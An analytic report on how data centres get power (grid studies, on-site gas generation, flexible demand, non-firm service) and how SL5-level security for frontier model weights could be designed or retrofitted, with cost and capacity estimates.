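Supporters of energy policy can reasonably reply that most of the computing capacity of 2029 doesn't exist yet. At the present growth rate, everything running today will make up only about 6% of the total in three years. The rest will need power at a new site or space at an old one. Owners will choose many of those locations in the next year or two, partly based on where they expect to get electricity.

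Unlike a single new site, a change in the rules can also help every later project. Suppose a region would have 10 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 and 18 GW a year later. If a reform lets every project open a year sooner, the region has the 18 GW at the end of 2029, or 80% more than it would have had. This benefit grows with the industry, while a single site becomes a smaller share of it. This is the best argument for PJM's plan, even though its first batch of projects may gain little. The argument holds only if the grid study is the main cause of delay for most projects, and the wait for transformers suggests that for many it isn't.

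The 16-fold example also assumes that buyers will find power for all those chips. In its fastest case, the chips sold in one quarter of 2029 need 23 GW, more than all the large sites in Epoch AI's database can draw today. If grids can't supply that much, companies' purchases won't keep doubling every nine months and will grow more slowly, perhaps at one of the lower rates in the table. Each gigawatt that a government had arranged in time would then matter more.

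Power lines and plants also last much longer than the chips they power. An owner who replaces chips every four years could run five generations on one 20-year connection, each doing more with the same electricity. A connection that opens in 2031 won't help anyone who reaches a usage limit this winter, but it could still power frontier models in the 2040s.

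## Whether on-site power and flexible demand can shorten the wait

An owner who doesn't want to wait for the grid has two main alternatives. It can generate electricity on site, or connect sooner by letting the grid operator cut its supply when power is short. Both are worth more where queues are long. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts the time from planning to connection at ten years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, seven in London and Virginia, and two and a half in Dallas.

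### Ways to generate power on site

Most of the large on-site plants planned for American data centres run on natural gas. The most efficient kind, a combined-cycle plant, burns gas in one turbine and uses the waste heat to drive a second one with steam. But the wait for these turbines has grown to up to seven years, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The three main manufacturers suffered when an earlier gas boom ended in the 2000s, and have raised prices rather than expand production much.

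Developers therefore buy smaller machines that they can get sooner. Some are aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to turn a generator. Others are reciprocating engines, which use pistons as ships' engines do, or fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it.

| Project | Equipment | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Gas turbines | 360 MW at first |
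| Stargate Frontier, Texas | 620 piston engines | 2.6 GW |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Fuel cells | 2.45 GW |
| SpaceX's Starbase site, Texas | Fuel cells | 4 GW |
| Google's Meitner Energy Center, Texas | Wind, solar, batteries and gas | Over 1 GW |

Some of these plans go far beyond what anyone has built. Before the AI boom, the fuel cells chosen for Project Jupiter usually powered sites of a few megawatts. SpaceX has only just applied for an air permit for its own fuel cells (Walton, 2026, *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells*). Solar panels need no fuel, but a data centre runs all night, so it also needs large batteries or another power source. The Google project includes gas as well as storage (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center*).

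On-site equipment can be a permanent power source or serve as bridge power. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of Enchanted Rock, whose generators power a site until the utility is ready and then stay as backup.

A permanent plant needs spare units because it can't draw power from the grid when a machine fails. Suppose a site needs ten turbines at full output, and each is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. With exactly ten, all of them work only 60% of the time. Two spares reduce the time with too little power to about 170 hours a year. A third reduces it to about 27 hours, but the owner then has to buy 30% more equipment. A plant with hundreds of small engines needs proportionally fewer spares, since each engine supplies only a small share of the power.

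### Backlogs, pipelines and air permits

As developers turned to smaller machines, the waits for those grew too. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes how Anthropic got around the queue with a $3.4 billion deal to take over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators from OnePWR, a Texas company. Anthropic should get its generators sooner, but the deal itself doesn't increase the total supply.

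Gas also has to reach the site. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline meant for Project Jupiter, and Cleanview thinks further objections could delay the project by years. Owners that rely on gas are also exposed to price rises, a risk Anthropic mentions in its IPO filing. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that power companies are also getting more calls from developers whose turbines have broken down and who lack the staff to repair them.

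The time needed to get an air permit varies widely between states. Texas often approves gas projects of up to 500 MW within a month, according to The Texas Tribune. One company applied on 23 December to install 206 generators with 519 MW of capacity and received its permit on 14 January. In New Jersey, opponents have repeatedly blocked a permit for 400 MW of engines at a data centre for Microsoft. If the developer can't get a permit as a "minor" source of pollution, it will have to apply as a "major" one, which would take years.

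Even Texas stopped issuing permits for on-site gas power for about two months in autumn 2026. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the state resumed in mid-November and approved about 5 GW within a week. Data centres there now have permits for about 26 GW, more than all 99 large sites in Epoch AI's database can draw. Much of the generating equipment has yet to arrive, and the governor-elect has promised another pause.

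Fast approval harms neighbours and the climate. The Texas Tribune reports that nine planned Texas plants could together emit more than 130 million tons of greenhouse gases a year under their permits, although actual emissions are usually lower.

### The power plant at Abilene

Crusoe, the company building OpenAI's Abilene campus, applied for a 360 MW gas plant around August 2024. Texas approved it six days later. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* explains that the developers used "permits by rule" and "standard permits", which normally cover small polluters.

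The permit removed one possible delay, but it didn't supply the first electricity by itself. Crusoe ordered turbines that December, and the first building started operating in September 2025, 13 months after the permit. By then the first two buildings could already draw power from the enlarged grid substation, so a slower permit might have made little difference to them.

It is also unclear how much the campus depends on the turbines. Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* quotes an application that describes them as "primary and backup power". Crusoe later said they were only for backup, according to KEYT, although the permit allows continuous use. Floodlight's thermal images from late March show one of the ten turbines running. Cleanview's profile calls the campus a hybrid and cites Crusoe's statement that it draws mainly on the Texas grid.

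The plant's developers have built ten turbines and 62 diesel generators, and they have asked to add 41 turbines and 18 generators.

Cleanview concludes that Stargate's sites are taking longer and costing more than those of OpenAI's competitors. The claim about time is partly right. Crusoe planned to finish Abilene's third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but Epoch AI dates their opening to late May. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses grid power, took four months less than Abilene to reach a gigawatt. But the two sites opened their first buildings equally fast, and Colossus 2, which has its own turbines, reached a gigawatt sooner than either. Abilene's delays are therefore poor evidence that on-site power is slow. New Carlisle's speed on grid power also doesn't help an owner whose utility can't supply a site until 2030.

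The claim about cost has better support. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. Cleanview says a building without a power plant typically costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. The generators probably explain only part of the $8–10 billion gap, since Anthropic's deal works out at $2 billion per gigawatt, or $2.6 billion with 30% spares. The rest may include installation, gas supply and the expense of working fast.

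The comparison also exaggerates the difference in lifetime cost, because the owner of a grid-connected site pays for power plants through its electricity bills. Even so, the extra cost is large for an owner who gains only a few months. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, an 18-month delay costs about $8.8 billion per gigawatt, so a plant that adds $8–10 billion would have to save roughly a year and a half to break even through speed alone. An owner with chips already in storage would break even with a smaller time saving.

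### Why the grid has room outside peak hours

Flexible demand avoids most of this expense by using power plants and lines that already exist. Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so planners build for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning. Much of that equipment stands idle for the rest of the year. Norris and colleagues found that average demand in 22 American grid regions was 53% of the peak.

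Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW, and its customers usually need 53 GW but sometimes need all 100. A new group of data centres wants 10 GW. If they draw full power at all times, the peak could reach 110 GW, and the region needs new plants. If they cut their demand whenever other customers need more than 90 GW, the existing plants are enough.

Norris and colleagues applied this idea to hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in regions that account for 95% of the country's peak demand. They took each region's highest summer and winter demand as the limit. Then they added a constant new load and calculated how much of it the region would have to cut, on average, to stay below the limit.

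| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load the regions could supply | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 |

The 0.25% is a share of the energy that the new load would use if it ran at full power all year. The study's summary describes it as a share of "maximum uptime", which could be misread as 0.25% of the hours in a year, or 22 hours. The cuts are spread over 85 hours and remove about a quarter of the load on average. Each lasts 1.7 hours on average, and the data centres keep at least half their power in 88% of the affected hours. Song and colleagues describe the figure as 0.25% of annual peak demand, but that would be less than 2 GW, far too little to make room for 76 GW.

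In this study, a cut means drawing less power from the grid, so a data centre with its own generators could make the cut while keeping all its chips running. This makes the condition easier to meet.

Most importantly, Norris and colleagues didn't check whether power lines could carry the electricity to the new sites, so a data centre could stay within the region's total and still overload a local line. They also didn't check how fast power plants could adjust their output. Their figures for the cuts are averages, and the cuts would be longer in bad years. Some regions may have more room than they estimate, because they left out the reserve plants that regions keep beyond what their highest past demand required. They call the result a first estimate and don't claim that the country can stop building.

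Spare grid capacity also varies by region. PJM could take 13.3 GW of new demand if that demand were cut by 0.25%, and 23.6 GW if it were cut by 1%. But PJM expects data centres to add 30 GW to its peak by 2030, so it would need some new power plants even on these favourable assumptions.

### Tests on working AI clusters

The Duke calculation assumes that data centres can cut their demand when asked. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on a cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips in London that drew 130 kW. For five days the cluster trained and adjusted models and processed batches of requests. National Grid and EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, asked it 22 times to change its power use, sometimes without warning.

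The requests imitated real events, including the surge in demand when British television viewers put the kettle on during a break in a football match and a sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019. The control software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. It ranked jobs by priority, then paused the less urgent ones or limited how much power their chips could draw.

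In the lightning test, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, it cut power by 40% in about a minute and held reductions of 10–40% for two to ten hours. It met all of the more than 200 power targets in the requests. High-priority jobs ran at almost full speed, while the software delayed flexible jobs until quieter periods.

A second experiment moved work between cities. Two identical clusters of 80 H100 chips, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and the other in Chicago, answered simulated customer requests. The researchers reduced power at Ashburn over 15 minutes and kept it low for three hours. About 10% of the requests moved to Chicago. Ashburn took about 30 milliseconds longer to start each answer, which few users would notice.

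These results are good evidence that the method works on small clusters with a mix of jobs. But a gigawatt campus is more than 7,000 times larger than the London cluster, and its cooling and electrical systems have to adjust too. The test also didn't include a training run that occupied the whole site, which would leave no lower-priority job to pause. The lead authors work for Emerald AI, which develops the software, though the grid companies chose the requests.

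### How much connection capacity flexibility saves

Planning models can include the power lines that the Duke study left out. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of hourly demand on a standard test network with three data centres. Without flexibility, the network could supply the data centres with 4,635 MW. The researchers then assumed that 40% of the computing work could move between sites and that another 20% could wait up to six hours.

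Delaying work increased the capacity by 21%, and moving it between sites increased it by 5%. Using both raised it by 34%, to 6,232 MW, without any new lines. The combined gain is larger than the sum because the owner can choose both the best time and the best place. However, the model assumes that the whole year's demand is known in advance and that one planner can coordinate all three sites, so competing companies would probably achieve less.

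A single site may be able to reduce its grid connection only slightly. In *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, Butt, Fatima and Li (2026) calculated how much solar panels, batteries and delayed work could reduce the grid connection needed by a site with 100 MW of computing equipment. Spending $100 million on solar panels and batteries reduced it by about 6% if demand was steady and 13% if demand was higher during business hours. With a $10 million budget, delaying 5% of the load by an hour barely reduced the connection further, though it replaced two-thirds of the battery.

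The results differ partly because the two studies assume different commitments from the site's owner. In the Houston model, the site gives up part of its connection for every hour of the year and still completes all its work. A site with steady demand has few quiet hours in which to catch up on delayed work. In the Duke calculation, the site keeps its full connection and gives up power only when the region is short of electricity. An owner who wants to connect a large site quickly should therefore ask for a full connection with occasional cuts rather than a permanently smaller one.

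Local lines can limit how much flexible demand helps. Fatima and Li (2026), in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity*, modelled a site on a local network with room for about 10.5 MW. Flexibility at the data centre added only 2–5% to that capacity, while rerouting power through other lines added more than 40%. Chen and Zheng (2026) modelled larger grids in *To Defer or To Shift?* and found that flexibility cut grid costs by 3–21%, with little benefit from delaying work by more than three hours. In some cases, flexibility made it worthwhile to build more power plants, because it gave the grid better access to cheap electricity.

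### Non-firm service in the central United States

Flexible demand shortens the wait only if the grid operator offers a contract that rewards it. Song and colleagues found that six of nine major grid operators already had some kind of non-firm connection or agreement to accept cuts, while the other three, including PJM, were planning or discussing one.

Southwest Power Pool (SPP) normally requires its customers to have enough generation to cover their demand. That generation often needs new transmission lines first, which can take years. Under the CHILLS service, which FERC approved in early June 2026, a large customer can use spare capacity on existing lines while it waits. SPP can cut the customer's supply when lines are full or the grid is in an emergency. The customer can stay on the service for up to seven years while it arranges firm supply, as Utility Dive reports.

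The customer also has to meet technical conditions. SPP's rules for large loads require live demand forecasts and equipment that lets the operator disconnect the site remotely, according to Climate Solutions Law. They also limit changes in demand to 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 500 MW data centre would need seven and a half minutes to cut its power by 30%, compared with 40 seconds for the London cluster. The grid operator wants a large site to change its demand predictably, because a sudden drop can also disturb the grid.

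SPP also offers a quicker study. It promises to study and approve a large customer within 90 days if the customer has new generation nearby or can use existing or planned plants, according to the American Public Power Association. The 90 days don't include construction. SPP asked for CHILLS to take effect only on 1 July 2026, so there is little experience yet of how many months it saves or how often customers' power is cut.

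### Lost chip hours against months gained

Even owners of expensive chips can have reason to accept non-firm service, which can be interrupted, if it connects them sooner. At Epoch AI's prices, computing hardware costs about $60,000 per chip, or $1.70 for every hour of a four-year life. Non-firm service wastes only a few of those hours, while a chip waiting for a grid connection sits idle the whole time.

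Suppose a site with 100,000 chips can open a year earlier on non-firm service. It gains 876 million chip hours that year, minus about 2.2 million if cuts average 0.25%. If firm service then begins, the cuts end, and the owner has gained almost a full year of computing.

The choice is harder if the cuts are permanent. The next table shows the case where they continue for 12 years and computing falls in proportion to power.

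| Share of energy cut | Full-power hours lost each year | Hours lost in 12 years | Earlier opening needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 263 | 11 days |
| 0.5% | 44 | 526 | 22 days |
| 1% | 88 | 1,051 | 44 days |
| 5% | 438 | 5,256 | 7 months |

A large training run could lose more, because a partial power cut might stop the whole run. If every cut in the 0.25% case stopped the whole site, the owner would lose 85 hours a year, and the site would have to open about six weeks earlier to make up for them. Restarting from the last saved copy would lose some more time. Opening a year early would still gain far more than these interruptions would lose.

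Data-centre owners still have reasons to hesitate over non-firm service, under which their power can be cut. Some have promised their customers uninterrupted service, and cuts may come when those customers are busiest. Owners also can't price a contract that doesn't limit the hours of cuts. A yearly cap on those hours, with compensation for any beyond it, would make non-firm service easier to finance.

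On-site generators can reduce the losses further. A site that uses them only during cuts needs far less fuel than one that runs on them all year, and it can manage with fewer spares. Abilene's 360 MW of turbines could replace about a third of the power of a gigawatt campus. In the Duke calculation, at least 60% of the hours with cuts require a reduction of a quarter or less, so the turbines could keep every chip running during those hours.

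## Whether security can be added later, and what it costs in capacity

An owner rushing to connect a site may settle the design of its walls, power systems and servers before anyone has decided how secure it must be. This does little harm if the owner can strengthen the site later, but otherwise a new security rule could bar an almost new campus from running the strongest models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists what a site would need to withstand attacks by the most capable states, which helps to show which protections can wait.

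### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. The task force's technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers and data-centre companies. Version 0.1 of the standard, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft that covers only the measures with the longest lead times.

It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The developer has to protect its weights, its research, the data that enters its models and the answers that come out. It is intended mainly for a developer whose models can almost do AI research by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to gain more from using its models for its own research than from selling access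 to them.

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several sites, including city offices, if two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link. The weights of the most sensitive models stay in "Weight Enclaves", smaller networks within the SL5 network that run only tested and cryptographically signed programs. A hardware limit on outgoing data would make copying the weights impractically slow, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

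Every machine on the network sits in a "Red Zone", a space that follows some of the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold secret information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, shielded to keep radio signals from escaping, with almost no windows. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Racks in the enclaves have their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power.

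The AI chips in an enclave must prove their identity, run only signed programs and resist tampering. They must also encrypt the data they exchange and control access to their memory, so that a compromised server can't read it. Chips on the market have some of these features but not all.

The standard sorts staff into five tiers by how much they can access. Only the top tier may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and two people must approve critical operations on the weights. The owner must also assess its suppliers continuously, inspect critical parts for tampering and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Outside data must stay in a separate area while the developer screens it for content designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet do this screening reliably against a skilled attacker.

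### The claim that work must start now

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It argues that preparation has to start now because some of it takes years. For example, a chip maker has to include the protections before it sends the finished design to the factory, so a customer who asks for them when the chip goes on sale has to wait for a later generation.

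The dates are plausible for buildings but leave little room for delay. At the pace of the first gigawatt sites, a site started in December 2026 would be finished between April 2028 and May 2029. If the owner waited until January 2028 to start, it would be finished between May 2029 and June 2030. The six-month goal is therefore realistic only for a site that already has suitable walls and chips. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a lead time for each requirement, so six months is a target rather than a forecast.

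Even if developers reach SL5 on schedule, it could come too late for its intended use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, on the present path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the task force's target.

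RAND gave a similar warning in 2024, calling for investment to begin at once. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk to AI safety researchers and policymakers, that the work was already about three years late.

### What an owner can retrofit

Thiergart and colleagues warn that facilities, hardware and organisational skills can't be ready at short notice, but they don't go through the requirements one by one. The table roughly sorts the requirements by what adding each one to a running site would involve.

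| Requirement | Can the owner add it later? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Signed software and two-person approval | Yes | Changing tools and working habits |
| Isolated network and limits on outgoing data | Yes | Replacing everything that relies on outside connections |
| Staff vetting | Yes | Time to investigate each person |
| Interlocking doors and alarms | Usually | Building work |
| Shielded racks | Partly | Taking chips out of service |
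| Shielded rooms | With difficulty | Rebuilding walls, floors and openings for pipes and cables |
| Chip protections | Only with new chips | Years of design work by the chip maker |
| Supplier checks | Mainly for later purchases | Limited knowledge of how suppliers handled installed parts |

Chip design is a less lasting obstacle than the building. If an owner replaces its chips every four years, an old site can get better-protected ones at the next replacement, provided that someone has designed them. The developer might also get some of the same protection from software, by allowing only combined operations that engineers have checked for leaks. This wouldn't need the chip maker's help but might be more complicated to run. The walls will outlast several generations of chips, so an owner has the most reason to decide on room shielding early.

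Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can isolate parts of its existing operations, though the effect on productivity is unknown. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to put inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Its public roadmap gives no figure for the loss. The project also left physical security largely aside, so it isn't evidence that a company could convert a building.

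The company has had more success with protection against tampering. It added digital signatures to all its internal token traffic (the text its models read and write) without needing a new building, and found one rare, harmless fault.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, are less hopeful about retrofitting. They designed a data centre to withstand state attackers by repeatedly removing unnecessary steps and features, and concluded from this work that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". Each remaining feature gives an attacker another possible way in, and users of an existing site depend on many of its features.

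Thiergart and colleagues publish no cost estimates, but an invented figure can illustrate when early preparation would be worthwhile. Suppose SL5 construction adds 20% to the cost of everything except computing equipment. At Epoch AI's prices, the extra cost is $2.8 billion for a gigawatt of servers. An owner who waits might have to pay the same amount later and close the site for six months. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a site of about that size earns nearly $2 billion a month at first, so the closure could cost about $12 billion in revenue. Paying early would then be worthwhile if the chance of needing SL5 were more than about one in five. That threshold would be higher if the owner could convert one building at a time, or if the extra construction cost more than 20%.

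### Isolation and service to customers

The standard contains no estimate of how much work a secured chip could do, but its rules show where capacity would be lost. The public can't reach any part of the SL5 network, so customers couldn't use a model there over the internet. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether inference could continue at SL5, but the 2026 standard allows it for internal work.

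Even if a developer made an exception for customers, it would run into the limit on outgoing data. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the developer wants stealing them to take at least a year. The enclave could then send out about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 16,000 tokens at four bytes each. If each chip generates 500 tokens a second, 32 chips would use up the allowance. A site with 100,000 chips would send out two terabytes in less than three hours. Compressing the text would help, but not nearly enough to keep a site of that size within the limit.

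Thiergart and colleagues accept that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave; otherwise, the developer needs other controls. Internal research can meet this condition more easily because the developer can combine results and remove the model's written reasoning before sending anything out. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet set the limit, which would depend on the size of the model and the attackers the developer expects.

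Activating SL5 would therefore not change the amount of frontier compute, but it would make the protected model unavailable to the public, as the export-control order did with Fable 5 in June. The developer could still sell access to less sensitive models from ordinary sites. The loss to customers would depend on how far those models lagged behind the protected one.

### Training across several sites

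Each Weight Enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer above the data limit has to use encrypted physical media, such as disks.

This rule conflicts with one way of coping with a shortage of power. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a developer can train a model across several data centres when a single site can't supply enough power or cooling. Microsoft connects some of its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables for this purpose. But long connections give attackers more places to intercept data.

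In ordinary training, the chips combine their results at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, a single site combines results 8,640 times a day, but two enclaves that exchange disks daily could do so only once. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that daily exchanges might work for some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. They call the idea speculative and are asking for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to replace the disks.

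The rule would barely hinder the training of models like most of those Anthropic released in 2026, since Colossus 2 alone could train one in under three days. It would be a greater problem for much larger training runs, or for developers whose chips are spread over many small sites. Those developers would need more power in one place, which is often harder to get than the same amount spread across several grids.

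Many research experiments could still run outside the enclaves, because the standard allows AI models to carry them out in confined environments on the wider SL5 network. The chips running these experiments would need Red Zones too, so the developer couldn't use just any spare capacity it rented.

### Staff and repairs

Keeping two authorised people on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time staff. A large campus would need many more, because technicians without top-tier clearance must have an escort the whole time. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware at large AI sites fails daily and sometimes hourly.

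For inference, slower repairs might reduce capacity only slightly. If 50 of a site's 100,000 chips failed each day and each repair waited an extra day for an escort, the delay would idle only 0.05% of the chips. Training is more vulnerable to delays because a single failed machine can halt a run. Better software for saving progress and working around failures would reduce these interruptions without letting more people into the building.

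Vetting may limit research more than repairs. Thiergart considers the US government's clearance process too slow for AI companies and points out that many of their technical staff aren't US citizens. Private checks are faster to set up but can't use all of the government's information. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private checks could be enough for SL5. If they aren't, the number of people who can work on the strongest models will partly depend on how quickly officials grant clearances.

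Protecting ideas raises a similar problem, because an important research secret may be only a few lines of code and could get past a limit on outgoing data. Secret government programmes protect such information by restricting what each person knows. Thiergart expects the extreme form of this restriction to reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

### RAND's design for inference sites

RAND's conclusion that builders could make an SL5 inference site today is compatible with the claim that SL5 takes years of preparation. RAND's site would only run finished models on fixed software, whereas the SL5 Standard has to allow researchers to train models and try out new code.

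Comer and Young made similar trade-offs in their design. They accepted delays and interruptions, chose custom equipment, and ruled out networking and software changes. They also restricted what could enter the site and kept on-site staff to a minimum. Such a site could suit a government that wants to analyse a large batch of documents overnight, but it would be a poor choice for a company whose programmers expect answers within seconds. It might also suit non-firm power service, since its users already accept interruptions.

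"Today" also refers to when work could begin. Even at the pace of Stargate Abilene, which had none of these protections, a project started in December 2026 would open its first building in about April 2028. The prototypes that RAND recommends could delay that opening.

RAND's summary of the design gives no cost or throughput figures, and Nevo's estimate for full-scale SL5 sites doesn't list the cost of security separately. A government can therefore judge more easily whether such a site is technically possible than whether it would be worth the money.

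### Official standards

In the NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson recommend building in security from the start, which they expect to cost less than fixing problems later. But the draft has no guidance on how to design the building or its power systems.

The draft is voluntary for companies, but in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects parts of the final version to appear in government contracts. This has already happened with SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. An owner who hopes to serve the government therefore has a commercial reason to prepare, even though the details could still change.

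The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from that catalogue and adding an overlay, a set of extra rules for AI sites. The SL5 Standard is such an overlay. The foundation also found that current data-centre standards rarely require adequate protection against escaping signals, except at classified sites. An owner could therefore meet every usual standard and still lack the shielding that is hardest to add later. Another gap the foundation identified is that intruders who reach the systems that restart servers and update their built-in software could spread through a whole cluster. The owner should put those systems on a separate network, which is easier to do at a running site than adding shielding.

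More detailed standards are on the way. The agenda for a July workshop by NIST (2026) included talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, a government framework for AI data-centre security, and AI705, which adapts the rules for rooms that handle secret information to frontier AI sites. AI705 is probably the most urgent for anyone designing a building now, because it covers secure work areas and signal leaks.

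Someone also has to check compliance. The SL5 Standard lets a company's own security chief approve its site, but Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that would give. RAND describes three stronger arrangements: government enforcement for high-risk developers, government approval of developers for federal work, and certification by an industry group.

### The security levels developers have reached

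Anthropic reports its security on its own scale, so it is unclear where it falls on RAND's. It says its strongest models have "ASL-3" protections, which it hopes will keep them "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". But it can't promise a particular level of protection against future attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams. The company doesn't commit to reaching that level on its own, but it promises to maintain or improve its current protections and to complete research projects on stronger ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

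The best outside estimate is Thiergart's informal guess in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Developers hadn't published their levels, and security may have improved in the 18 months since. If a government required SL4 for the strongest models now, developers would probably struggle to show that any of their large sites qualified, partly because no official test exists.
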